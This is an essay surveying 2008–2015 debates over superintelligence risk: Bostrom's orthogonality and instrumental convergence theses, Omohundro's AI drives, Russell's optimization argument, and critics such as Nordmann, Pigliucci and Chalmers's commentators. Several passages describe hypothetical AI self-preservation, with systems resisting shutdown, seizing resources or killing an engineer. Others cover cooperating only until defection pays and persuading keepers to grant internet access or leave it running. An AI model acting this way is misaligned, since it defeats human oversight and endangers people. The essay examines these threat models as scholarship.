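# Philosophers who dismissed the risk from superintelligent AI, 2008–2015

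## The argument the skeptics were answering

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all cognitive domains, whether or not it is conscious. None existed between 2008 and 2015, but a small group of researchers argued that people might one day build one and that it could be very dangerous. Some academic philosophers, and other critics who made philosophical arguments, answered that this danger did not deserve attention. Some held that computers cannot have goals, some that believing such machines would come was a kind of faith, and others that the prospect was remote or that talk of it was hype.

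Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave an early version of the case for risk in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, defended much the same position. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk repeated the warning in public, and many people then heard the conclusion without the reasoning. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* complains that most readers of the press coverage probably learned only that Hawking found AI scary.

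The reasoning has five premises:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It may arrive this century, or later.
3. Its goals need not be good ones (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Most goals would lead it to seek resources and to resist interference (the instrumental convergence thesis).
5. Controlling such a system is hard.

If all five hold, whoever builds a superintelligence before learning how to control one risks a catastrophe, possibly the end of humanity, even if nobody intends harm. Authors differed in emphasis, and the philosopher David Chalmers published his own version in 2010, but the dismissals can be checked against this list.

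### Whether and when

MIRI supports the first premise with the example of the brain, a physical system that models its surroundings and chooses actions by their likely results. Other physical systems should be able to do the same, whether or not one calls the brain's processes computation. Machines that did this could have large advantages over people in speed and size. The argument doesn't require them to be conscious, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is neutral on whether they would be.

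Supporters often added an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that did it better than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion.'" The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, in a short essay excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, breaks the process into four steps. A system has to run experiments on the world and use them to uncover simplifying structures that let it avoid problems that would otherwise take too much computation. It then has to design and build new computing mechanisms and algorithms, and give these the autonomy and resources to repeat the cycle. Dietterich sees danger only in the final step, and he thinks engineers can easily limit what a new system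 may use. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who quotes Good in the same collection, doubts that intelligence is so powerful. He suspects that a mind a thousand times faster than a human one would still have found no solution to the troubles of the Middle East.

The five premises could hold without an explosion, but an explosion would leave people little time to notice a mistake and correct it. *Why We Need Friendly AI* describes another way people could run short of time. If hardware becomes cheap and plentiful before anyone works out the software for general intelligence, there will be a "computing overhang" when the software arrives, and copies of the first such system could soon outnumber people.

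Bostrom and MIRI claimed very little about when general AI would arrive. MIRI reports a 2013 survey in which the most cited AI researchers estimated when machines would match an ordinary person in most lines of work. The median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. Bostrom thought these answers put too little weight on late arrival. A 10% chance that such machines would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, seemed too low to him. He wanted work on safety to start early because the task was difficult. MIRI likewise argues that it would be little comfort to learn that general AI was 200 years away if safe general AI was 250 years away.

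### Kurzweil's forecast

Many readers knew a different story about the future of AI, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a computer must pass for a human in conversation, around 2029, and that the "Singularity" would come in the mid-2040s. He based these dates on exponential trends in technology. The best known is Moore's law, the doubling of circuit density about every two years. By "Singularity" Kurzweil meant that human intelligence would be multiplied by billions, and he looked forward to it. Other authors use the word more loosely, for the supposed point at which machines pass human intelligence and then improve themselves rapidly.

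Bostrom's argument is a warning that doesn't rely on a date or an exponential curve, but it was easy to confuse with forecasts of a singularity. In November 2014, the physicist Lee Smolin wrote in an online discussion of AI that those who worried about a singularity seemed to offer only "a prediction based on Moore's law." MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) replies that neither MIRI nor Bostrom argues this way, and that progress in most parts of AI is too hard to measure for anyone to draw such a curve.

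The difference matters for judging the skeptics, several of whom had Kurzweil in mind. Showing that exponential trends always flatten out seriously weakens the case for the date of 2029, but it doesn't affect the claim that a superintelligence, whenever it came, might have bad goals.

### Orthogonality

In Bostrom's words, the thesis is that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, almost every point would be a possible agent. Some brilliant agents would care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about calculating the digits of pi.

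A natural objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would come to see what is good and would then want to do it. Bostrom replies that this objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. He also gives three answers that don't depend on Hume. An agent might have moral beliefs that motivate it, but also a standing desire strong enough to override them. It might be highly intelligent without having the relevant moral beliefs. Or a powerful system might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires, yet still steered reliably toward some outcome.

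Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers give the word. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pains that will fall on a future Tuesday, and Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because such a man could still plan superbly. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, a system could be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

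Bostrom admits a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A larger limit is that the thesis concerns only what is possible, so it could be true even if every superintelligence ever built turned out to be kind. To show that a superintelligence may well have bad goals, and not only that it could, Bostrom needs a further claim, that a goal such as calculating pi is easier to build into a machine than human values are. He thinks this is probably true, but it is a judgment about engineering that the thesis does not prove.

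### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro argued that a machine might be dangerous even if its goal sounded harmless, and his standard example was a robot built to play chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Being switched off is a very bad outcome for the chess robot because it could no longer play, so it will act to prevent that. It will also try to get more computing power, which would improve its play. And it will resist having checkers added to its goal, because it would then play less chess.

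Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless designers explicitly counteracted them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he argues that the robot would break into computers and rob banks to pay for chess tutors. If an engineer kept trying to unplug it, it would have a reason to kill the engineer, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalls that some listeners stood up at his lectures, red in the face and screaming, while his nine-year-old nephew followed the logic without trouble.

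Bostrom gives the idea a more careful form. Certain things would raise the chance of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for it by still being there.
- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent is more likely to serve its present goals later if it still has them later.
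- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning leads to better decisions about almost anything.
- **Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
- **Resource acquisition.** Matter, energy and time are useful for nearly every project.

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people file tax returns, he notes, but no one would say they have a drive to do so. He also makes a somewhat weaker claim than Omohundro, who argued that a self-improving system would try to remove its own irrationalities. In Omohundro's example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources. Bostrom replies to this kind of argument that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies, and may save effort, if it never expects to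 meet anyone able to exploit them.

An agent without efficient technology may also find that gathering more resources uses up more than it brings in, and one that faces equally strong rivals may find that they have already taken everything within reach. The thesis is strongest for a system with a far-reaching goal and no serious opposition. For weaker systems, it describes a reason to act that other reasons may easily outweigh.

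The 2014 book keeps both theses. Its passage on a superintelligence that calculates pi, as MIRI quotes it, follows the end of the 2012 paper almost word for word: in many situations, such a system would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself.

### Control, and Russell's short statement

If the fourth premise is right, the machine has a reason to resist being switched off or locked in. Omohundro told his audience in 2008 that an intelligent system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If programmers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build another system to do the forbidden work. Good behavior would also be weak evidence of safety. Bostrom points out that an agent may cooperate with people only as long as cooperation serves its goal. If its goal is to calculate digits of pi, it may stop cooperating when it expects to calculate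 more without people's help. MIRI rated the problem harder than climate change and thought it would take several decades of preparation. These arguments rest on imagined cases that nobody could then test on a superintelligence, so the fifth premise is less settled than the two theses before it. Dietterich, who was confident that engineers can simply limit resources, directly denied this premise.

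Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, states the argument briefly in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He writes that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them (k < n), "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. He compares this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

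A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that a system divides 100 units of electric power between a factory and a hospital, giving f units to the factory and h to the hospital. The factory makes one widget per unit of power, and the system's score is the number of widgets, so the score depends on f but not on h. A split of 60 and 40 scores 60. Moving one unit from the hospital to the factory raises the score to 61, and each further unit adds another point, so the best plan is f = 100 and h = 0. The system takes the hospital's power without having any attitude to the hospital, because its designers left the hospital out of the score.

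Diminishing returns do not change the outcome. If the factory's output were the square root of f, the last unit would raise it only from about 9.95 to 10, but that is still a gain, and no loss in the score offsets it. Including the hospital in the score may not be enough either. With a score of f + 0.5h, each unit moved to the factory adds one point and subtracts half a point, so the hospital again ends with nothing. A rule that h must never fall below 30 does work, and the system then gives the factory 70 units and the hospital 30. But if a school also draws on the supply and the designers forgot it, the school gets nothing.

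The example assumes that the factory and the hospital share one supply and that the system controls how much each gets. A hospital with its own generator, which the system couldn't control, would be safe, and Russell's "often" allows for such cases. Capability matters because a more capable system could control more of the world, perhaps including the generator.

Whether the system maximizes also matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* observes that Russell's claim is less obvious when a system only has to bring a variable to some ordinary value. If the score is −(f − 60)², it is highest when the factory gets exactly 60 units, and the hospital can keep its 40. But if the factory's supply swings at random, five units up or down with equal chance, the expected score is minus the variance, or −25, even though the average is right. The system can cancel the swings and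 raise the score to zero by holding back five of the hospital's units as a reserve. In a similar case from Bostrom, an agent whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips keeps using resources to check that it really made 32. In the power example, the hospital loses five units under the modest target, whereas the maximizer took everything, so modesty helps a good deal. It is harder to say how much it would help with a system that could reach far more than one power supply.

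### How a dismissal can meet the two theses

Critics can treat orthogonality or convergence in one of three ways. They *contest* a thesis if they argue against it, for instance by claiming that great intelligence brings benevolence. They *accept* it if they grant it or use it in their own argument. They *bypass* it if they don't address it, for instance by arguing only that no machine will ever be superintelligent.

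A critic can reasonably bypass some of the premises, because the case for risk needs all of them. If superintelligence is impossible, its goals don't matter, so a critic who refutes the first premise can ignore the third and fourth. But showing only that superintelligence is unlikely lowers the risk without removing it, and the critic must then argue how large the remaining risk is. Showing that it is far off doesn't refute the second premise, which allows for late arrival, so the critic must also argue that early work would be useless or that other problems deserve the effort more.

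The main dismissals appeared over about seven years:

- **2008:** Alfred Nordmann writes in an issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on the singularity.
- **2008–2012:** Robert Geraci and Diane Proudfoot compare hopes for AI with religion.
- **2009–2012:** Philosophers reply to David Chalmers.
- **2012:** Selmer Bringsjord charges that belief in the singularity is faith.
- **October 2014:** John Searle reviews Bostrom's book in *The New York Review of Books*, a piece that Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014) counts among several challenges to AI that autumn.
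- **November 2014:** The website Edge publishes a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, *The Myth Of AI* (2014), with replies from Rodney Brooks, Steven Pinker and others.
- **January 2015:** Nearly 200 people, Daniel Dennett among them, answer Edge's yearly question, which is about machines that think.
- **2015:** Luciano Floridi argues against believers and disbelievers alike.

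## Alfred Nordmann and the 2008 IEEE Spectrum issue on the singularity

In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large engineers' association, published a special report on the singularity. Its editors invited articles from about half a dozen people, most of whom had not publicly taken a side. The science writer John Horgan and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote about consciousness, Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about the future of machine intelligence, and the economist Robin Hanson about the economy such machines might create. The nanotechnology researcher Richard Jones, the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann explained where they thought believers in the singularity were short-sighted. The last article came from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist whose 1993 essay had started the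 modern singularity movement.

The main target was Kurzweil's hope that people now alive could upload their minds to computers and live indefinitely. In the issue's opening editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the journalist Glenn Zorpette accepted that the brain is a kind of computer and that a machine could in time reproduce all its functions, including consciousness, but he objected to the timetable. He wrote that a conscious computer 400 years from now is no help to someone who fears death, so believers want it within about 25 years. In *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, Koch and Tononi (2008) also expected people to create consciousness artificially, but only "eventually." Zorpette gave one sentence to the possibility that superintelligent machines would prey on people, an idea he attributed to science fiction writers.

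### Nordmann on trends

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, used "singularity" to cover several predictions, including superintelligent conscious beings, nanorobots in the bloodstream and uploaded minds in a virtual paradise. He thought that believers reached all of these by extrapolating from exponential growth in technology, and he criticized that reasoning on two points.

Nordmann began by denying that technology is speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, airplanes, nuclear power, antibiotics and most vaccines, and over the same period child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen the arrival of the information age and the birth-control pill, but he thought the inventions of his own lifetime had made much less difference. Believers in the singularity point to a chart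 of productivity that is nearly flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. Nordmann attributed the rise to capitalism, because new markets and a finer division of labor can raise output without any new technology.

This is the weaker half of his case. A comparison of two lifetimes depends on which inventions one counts. A reader signing as TomC commented under Nordmann's article that he had started with the same impression but abandoned it as he listed what had changed since about 1957, from MRI scans to container shipping. The figure for child mortality is firmer, but it measures how much technology improved people's lives, and computing could advance quickly even while medicine advanced slowly.

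Nordmann then granted the acceleration for the sake of argument and asked what would follow. He pointed out that Moore's law held partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent huge sums to meet it. They also expected it to run into physical limits. Believers in the singularity extended it indefinitely and applied the same curve to biology, nanotechnology and the study of the mind, where no industry was following such a plan.

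Nordmann's main example was a device that lets paralyzed patients spell out words by concentrating. In 2002 patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer, and in 2006 they could send 40, or five letters. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) quotes the draft minutes of a workshop, according to which the device might match natural speech by 2020 at "a similar rate of progress."

Those two measurements can support very little. Speech at 150 words a minute, with five letters to a word and eight bits to a letter, comes to 6,000 bits a minute. If the device gains the same amount each year, 9.5 bits a minute, it reaches only 173 bits a minute in 2020 and doesn't match speech until about 2630. If it improves twentyfold every four years, it passes speech by about 2013 and reaches 1.4 million bits a minute in 2020. Both curves fit the data perfectly, but neither matches the date given in the minutes.

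Nordmann also doubted that any such curve existed. The patient has to concentrate hard to send each bit, and this is slower and more tiring than talking. Removing that effort would require knowing how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain, and improving the existing device would not provide that knowledge.

### Why the story persuades

Nordmann traced part of the singularity's appeal to two old causes, simplicity and optimism about technology. He thought a newer cause was that research on cells or on chips with billions of transistors now needs people from many disciplines, none of whom can check all the others' work. An engineer who would attack an extravagant claim in engineering takes a similar claim from a physiologist on trust. They all hope that their contributions will combine into something impressive, and they apply for money together on that basis. Nordmann argued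 that scientists therefore have little incentive to challenge outrageous claims.

This is a plausible account of how intelligent people could keep believing a false forecast. But a true forecast could spread in the same way, so the account gives a reason to check the evidence but can't replace checking it. TomC objected more directly that a history of acceleration would support the idea of a singularity but isn't necessary for it. The idea depends on whether people can build an AI that improves itself, which Nordmann's article barely discusses.

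### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann also complained in the magazine that dreams of transformation divert public debate from problems that technology is already causing. He had made this case at length in a 2007 article on the ethics of nanotechnology and of human enhancement, meaning technology that would remove people's physical and mental limits. In it he described an error he called the "if and then" syndrome. A writer starts with a technology that might exist one day, adds a consequence that seems to demand attention now, and by the end of the sentence is treating the technology as if it were on its way. Luciano Floridi later made a similar complaint about conditionals.

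Nordmann's clearest example concerns aging. Spelled out, the slide has three steps:

1. If people could ever conquer aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder.
2. Research is going to produce the treatment.
3. Therefore anyone who questions whether the research can succeed within a relevant period is complicit in murder.

Nordmann calls the first statement "true and perfectly legitimate." It would be just as true if the chance of ever conquering aging were one in a million, because a conditional doesn't indicate how likely its condition is. The accusation in the third statement depends on the second, which nobody has argued for and usually goes unstated. The result is a duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed.

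Nordmann did not attribute the full accusation to anyone, so it may be a caricature, but some of his other examples are real. For instance, James Wilsdon of the think tank Demos wrote as if enhancement technologies were already moving from fiction to the laboratory and would then go on sale. He made this claim in half a sentence, which included no evidence that such products are possible.

Nordmann found the same fault in a passage by Bostrom about AI. Bostrom had written in 2006 that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption that could be false, and that it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that this treats uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely. He compared it to creationists' demand that biologists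 either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as one more unproven theory.

The criticism is partly fair. We learn almost nothing about how probable an event is from the fact that it might happen, and Bostrom suggested a balance he hadn't shown when he wrote "at least as unwarranted". But he concluded only that people should consider the possibility, which requires much less than even odds. A 5% chance of human-level AI by 2050 would be enough if the consequences were large.

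### Roache's reply

Nordmann rejected this style of ethics for three reasons. He argued that it relies on credulity, that it wastes ethical concern, which he called a scarce resource, and that it raises questions that make no sense, because people can't really imagine being something other than what they are. The last reason applies to human enhancement but hardly to dangerous machines, since a person can fear a machine without imagining becoming one. The scarcity argument applies to both. Richard Jones, who also wrote for the *Spectrum* issue, explained it in *Against nanoethics*: worrying about something that may never happen takes attention away from other concerns.

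The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered this point in 2008. If ethicists refused to discuss speculative cases, she argued, science would progress without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would have to stop. She considered the issue of speculation a red herring. She thought ethicists should focus on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, which need not be the most current or most likely problem. She noted that, by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a very unlikely outcome is worth preparing for if it would be bad enough.

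Suppose a present problem will certainly kill 100 people, while a remote catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 1,000 lives, ten times as many, so Roache is right that remoteness alone doesn't decide which problem should come first. But priority also depends on how many deaths we can prevent. If a year's effort would prevent half the deaths from the present problem, it saves 50 lives. If the same effort would cut the chance of the catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 0.99 in 1,000, it saves 10 lives on average, and the present problem should come first.

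Roache's standard therefore works only if the probabilities aren't inflated, and Nordmann's complaint was that sliding from "if" to "then" inflates them. She set that complaint aside, along with his claim about unintelligible questions, because she didn't think either was a compelling case against speculation by itself. One could accept parts of both views and hold that ethicists may discuss remote cases, provided they say how remote the cases are. Armin Grunwald, another contributor to the debate, held a similar view. He accepted that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, but he wanted its standing as knowledge made clear, and he would not call the result applied ethics.

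### Horgan and Pinker

Horgan based his argument on how little anyone knows about the brain. The specialists he cites in IEEE Spectrum's *The consciousness conundrum* (2008) say that enthusiasts who expect biological and nonbiological intelligence to merge soon are naive about the brain's complexity. In the same article, the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman said that each brain is unique and changes constantly in response to new experiences. Zorpette added that Horgan, Koch, Tononi and the journalist Sally Adee all agreed on how little brain research had explained, with "almost nothing" known about how the brain creates consciousness.

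This is a serious objection to uploading. To copy a person, engineers would have to capture the details of one particular brain, and Edelman's remark suggests that knowing how brains work in general would not be enough. The objection has less force against superintelligence, which need not be conscious or built like a brain. Someone who doesn't know how the brain produces intelligence also doesn't know how much of its complexity a machine could do without. That ignorance is a reason to distrust both a confident date of 2045 and a confident "not for centuries." Koch and Tononi agreed with Horgan about how little was known but still expected conscious machines.

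The psychologist Steven Pinker contributed only a few sentences. He saw no reason to believe in a coming singularity, arguing that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible. He also denied that sheer processing power magically solves problems. *If You Insist* (Pinker, 2009) makes the same argument with more examples, including domed cities and nuclear-powered cars, which forecasters had confidently predicted but never came.

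These failures show that a vivid forecast deserves little trust, but they don't show that the future will bring little change. Pinker observed that the film *2001* predicted humanlike computers but left out laptops and word processing, so it missed a large change as well as predicting a false one. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that the cognitive feats of brains have a physical explanation, so his skepticism, at least by then, didn't depend on anything special about brains.

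### Feasibility and goals

Nordmann, Horgan and Pinker all argued about feasibility. Their arguments mainly challenge the second premise of the case for risk, that superintelligence may arrive this century or later. They are much stronger as arguments against its arrival this century than against its ever arriving.

Nordmann also makes a distinction that bears on the first premise. Physical possibility covers everything the laws of nature allow, while technical possibility covers only what people can build. MIRI's example of the brain shows that physical systems can be intelligent, but not that engineers can build an intelligent system, let alone one that surpasses people. This gap is real, but it doesn't show that nobody will ever build such a system.

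In what they wrote around the time of the issue, all three men argued about whether and when superintelligent machines would come. They did not discuss what goals such machines would have (orthogonality) or what they would do to reach them (instrumental convergence). Pinker took up the question of goals later, in his 2015 essay. It would be unfair to blame the three much for omitting these questions in 2008, since Omohundro had presented his argument about drives only three months before the issue appeared, and Bostrom's paper on orthogonality was four years away. Still, Nordmann complained that the singularity was popular with "enthusiasts and doomsayers alike," so he evidently meant his criticism to cover the pessimists too. It does cover those who relied on the same curves as Kurzweil.

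Vinge's closing essay came closer to discussing danger. In a passage that Gizmodo reprinted, he imagined researchers whose experiment finally succeeds and transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on how fast malicious software spreads and partly on the rise of humans, who could change their surroundings far faster than other animals could. The passage covers how quickly such a system might act, but not what goals it would have.

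### When the "if" stays in place

Nordmann accepted some conditional arguments. Philosophers have long used improbable cases, such as Descartes's demon who deceives people about everything they perceive, to learn about values or knowledge. He welcomed this use because nobody has to believe in the demon. He also accepted warnings about global warming, where people had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible and then looked for ways to stop it.

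Vinge had already presented the danger of a singularity as openly conditional. In his lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing," added that it could be catastrophic, and asked how to make the bad versions less likely. He then listed several routes to it, each beginning with "What if." Orthogonality and convergence are also conditional, because they describe what a highly intelligent agent could want and would tend to do if one existed. Someone can accept both without expecting any such agent, so the "if and then" critique doesn't count against either.

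The objection does count against moving straight from the two theses to a demand for money or laws. If the danger is only a thought experiment, like Descartes's demon, it doesn't justify either. Anyone who wants action has to estimate how likely the "if" is and defend the estimate. The survey of AI researchers that MIRI cited was an attempt to do this, with separate dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Such estimates may be poor, but critics can challenge a stated 10% more easily than an unstated assumption that the "if" is certain.

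Nordmann would probably still have preferred to wait. He had described with approval an approach of entering the debate only as particular problems arise, as ethicists had done with the toxicity of nanoparticles. That works when the first harm is small enough to learn from. But if Omohundro was right that a capable system would resist being switched off, the first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it, and waiting would be a poor policy even for an unlikely danger. To defend waiting in this case, Nordmann would have needed to answer the convergence argument.

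## Philosophers' replies to David Chalmers, 2009–2012

Nordmann had complained that writers on the singularity moved from "if" to "then" without arguing for the "if." David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, tried to supply the missing argument. He presented it in talks in 2009 and published it in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* as *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). He wrote that academics had mostly ignored the subject, perhaps because it was so speculative. He set out his argument as numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion could see which premises they had to deny.

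The journal then ran a symposium of 26 commentaries, and Chalmers responded to them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He counted about 15 as endorsing a singularity or discussing it sympathetically, three as mildly skeptical and seven as wholeheartedly skeptical. Nine of the contributors were academic philosophers. Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz were among the mild skeptics. Selmer Bringsjord was the only philosopher who was wholeheartedly skeptical, and he argued from the theory of computation that one of the premises had to be false. Most of the philosophers who took part did not dismiss the idea, but the journal had invited the commentaries, so these figures don't show what philosophers in general thought.

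### From AI to AI++

By "singularity" Chalmers meant an intelligence explosion of the kind Good had described. He distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

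1. People will create AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. Therefore, AI++ will also arrive within centuries.

Each line is qualified by "absent defeaters," meaning unless something such as a war intervenes. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years, but he thought the chance of seeing it before 2100 was more than half. He thought the main difficulty was finding the right algorithms, so he didn't base these estimates on the growth of computing power.

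Chalmers gave two arguments for premise 1. First, the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior, and the simulation would be AI. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human designers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. By 2012 he gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role, partly because Bostrom and Carl Shulman had raised the possibility in their commentary that intelligence evolves only through extraordinary luck. People would still find themselves on a planet where it had evolved, because planets without it have no observers.

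Premise 2 depends on whether people create AI by a method that they can easily improve. Biological reproduction is not such a method, since, as Chalmers pointed out, getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more exactly wouldn't make it more intelligent either. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and Chalmers expected that copied brains would at least help people find an improvable method.

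Premise 3 is Good's intelligence explosion. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought this was the premise's most crucial assumption and perhaps the best one for an opponent to challenge.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban on research or a lack of interest could be one. Chalmers thought bans and lack of interest were more likely than disasters to prevent a singularity. His definition doesn't cover everything that might prevent one. For example, if people never become able to build AI, that makes premise 1 false but isn't a defeater.

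### Hume, Kant and the values of machines

Chalmers treated the question of what a superintelligence would want separately from these premises, two years before Bostrom published the orthogonality thesis. He framed it as a disagreement between Hume and Kant. On Hume's view, a system could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. Kant held that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence goes along with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion", and people could expect a superintelligence to be benign.

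Chalmers saw several ways this hopeful reasoning could fail. A system might be intelligent without being rational. Kant's sense of "rationality" might already include morality, in which case a very intelligent system could lack that kind of rationality. And even if intelligence does influence values, it may not make them moral. The Kantian view also poses a problem for designers, because a more intelligent system might judge the values they gave it irrational and reject them. Chalmers leaned toward Hume but said he couldn't be certain. He therefore accepted something close to orthogonality, though less confidently than Bostrom later did.

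Chalmers also thought that a powerful system could be disastrous even if it had no hostile values. He wrote that if it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. He mentioned that machines and humans might compete for space and energy, and cited Omohundro's work. His argument for a singularity doesn't require the convergence thesis, but his account of the danger uses a similar idea.

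### Pigliucci's objections

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science, heard Chalmers speak in New York in November 2009 and criticized the talk the next day on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009). He concluded that Chalmers read too much science fiction. His first objection, like Nordmann's, was that nobody should extrapolate a trend, in this case the growth of computing power, without understanding what causes it. Chalmers denied at the talk that he had used the word "extrapolation," but several colleagues Pigliucci asked remembered Chalmers using it several times. Either way, the objection does not apply to Chalmers's published argument, in which he rejects extrapolation from hardware as a guide.

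Pigliucci also complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and had given no reasons for his premises, although the burden of proof falls on whoever makes a novel claim. A reader who linked to a recording of the talk replied that Chalmers had defined the terms. The 2010 paper contains both definitions and reasons. Pigliucci was right about the burden of proof. A critic could still say the paper's reasons for the proportionality thesis are thin.

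Pigliucci's objection to defeaters was stronger. He argued that if a defeater can be anything that gets in the way, Chalmers had only claimed that "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)." That argument would be empty, but Chalmers explains in the paper that he doesn't define a defeater this way because it would make the conclusion nearly trivial. Chalmers thanks audiences at several universities, including the one where Pigliucci heard him, so criticism of this kind may have led him to add the explanation.

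Only one of the objections in Rationally Speaking gives a positive reason to doubt that there will be AI. Pigliucci suggested that human intelligence may not be algorithmic, at least not in the way computer programs are. As evidence, he said that computers already greatly exceeded the human mind in power and speed but were nowhere near intelligent. A commenter, ppnl, disputed the comparison, noting that a processor of the time had about 730 million transistors, whereas a brain has about 100 billion neurons, each of which does much more than a transistor. Pigliucci answered that neurons don't work like transistors, but this difference makes it harder to say that computers had overtaken the brain.

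Premise 1 could be true even if Pigliucci was right about algorithms. Chalmers notes that AI doesn't have to be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If the brain relies on some other physical process, engineers might build a machine that uses it. Pigliucci agreed that the activity of a physical brain produces intelligence, which is the starting point of the argument from simulation. His objection could at most show that building AI would be harder and take longer.

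Pigliucci discussed the danger only briefly. Chalmers had suggested keeping an early system inside a virtual world, with no direct access to this one, and had worried that it might "leak" out. Pigliucci asked whether it would leak like a hologram in *Star Trek*, and said that the easiest protection was to unplug the computer. In the paper, Chalmers explains that only information has to leak. People must observe a system to learn anything from it, and whatever they observe can influence them. A superintelligence that could talk to people might offer to cure diseases or end poverty in exchange for internet access. It could also persuade them not to unplug it.

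Chalmers believed that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed, but that isolation might contain weaker systems for a while. Pigliucci's suggestion is reasonable for those weaker systems. It amounts to denying that control is hard, and it doesn't address orthogonality or convergence, since he didn't ask what the system would want or whether it would try to keep itself running.

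### Dennett and the internet

In his commentary, *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), Daniel Dennett returned to his long-running argument with Chalmers about consciousness. His opening, reprinted in the Man Without Qualities blog post *Chalmers' Singularity* (2012), praises Chalmers's clarity and calls his paper "a mystery story of sorts." The mystery was how Chalmers could believe both that a computer might be conscious and that physical facts don't fully explain consciousness. Chalmers replied that the two beliefs concern different questions, namely which physical systems are conscious and how consciousness is related to the physical processes that accompany it. He added that his views on consciousness played only a marginal role in his paper.

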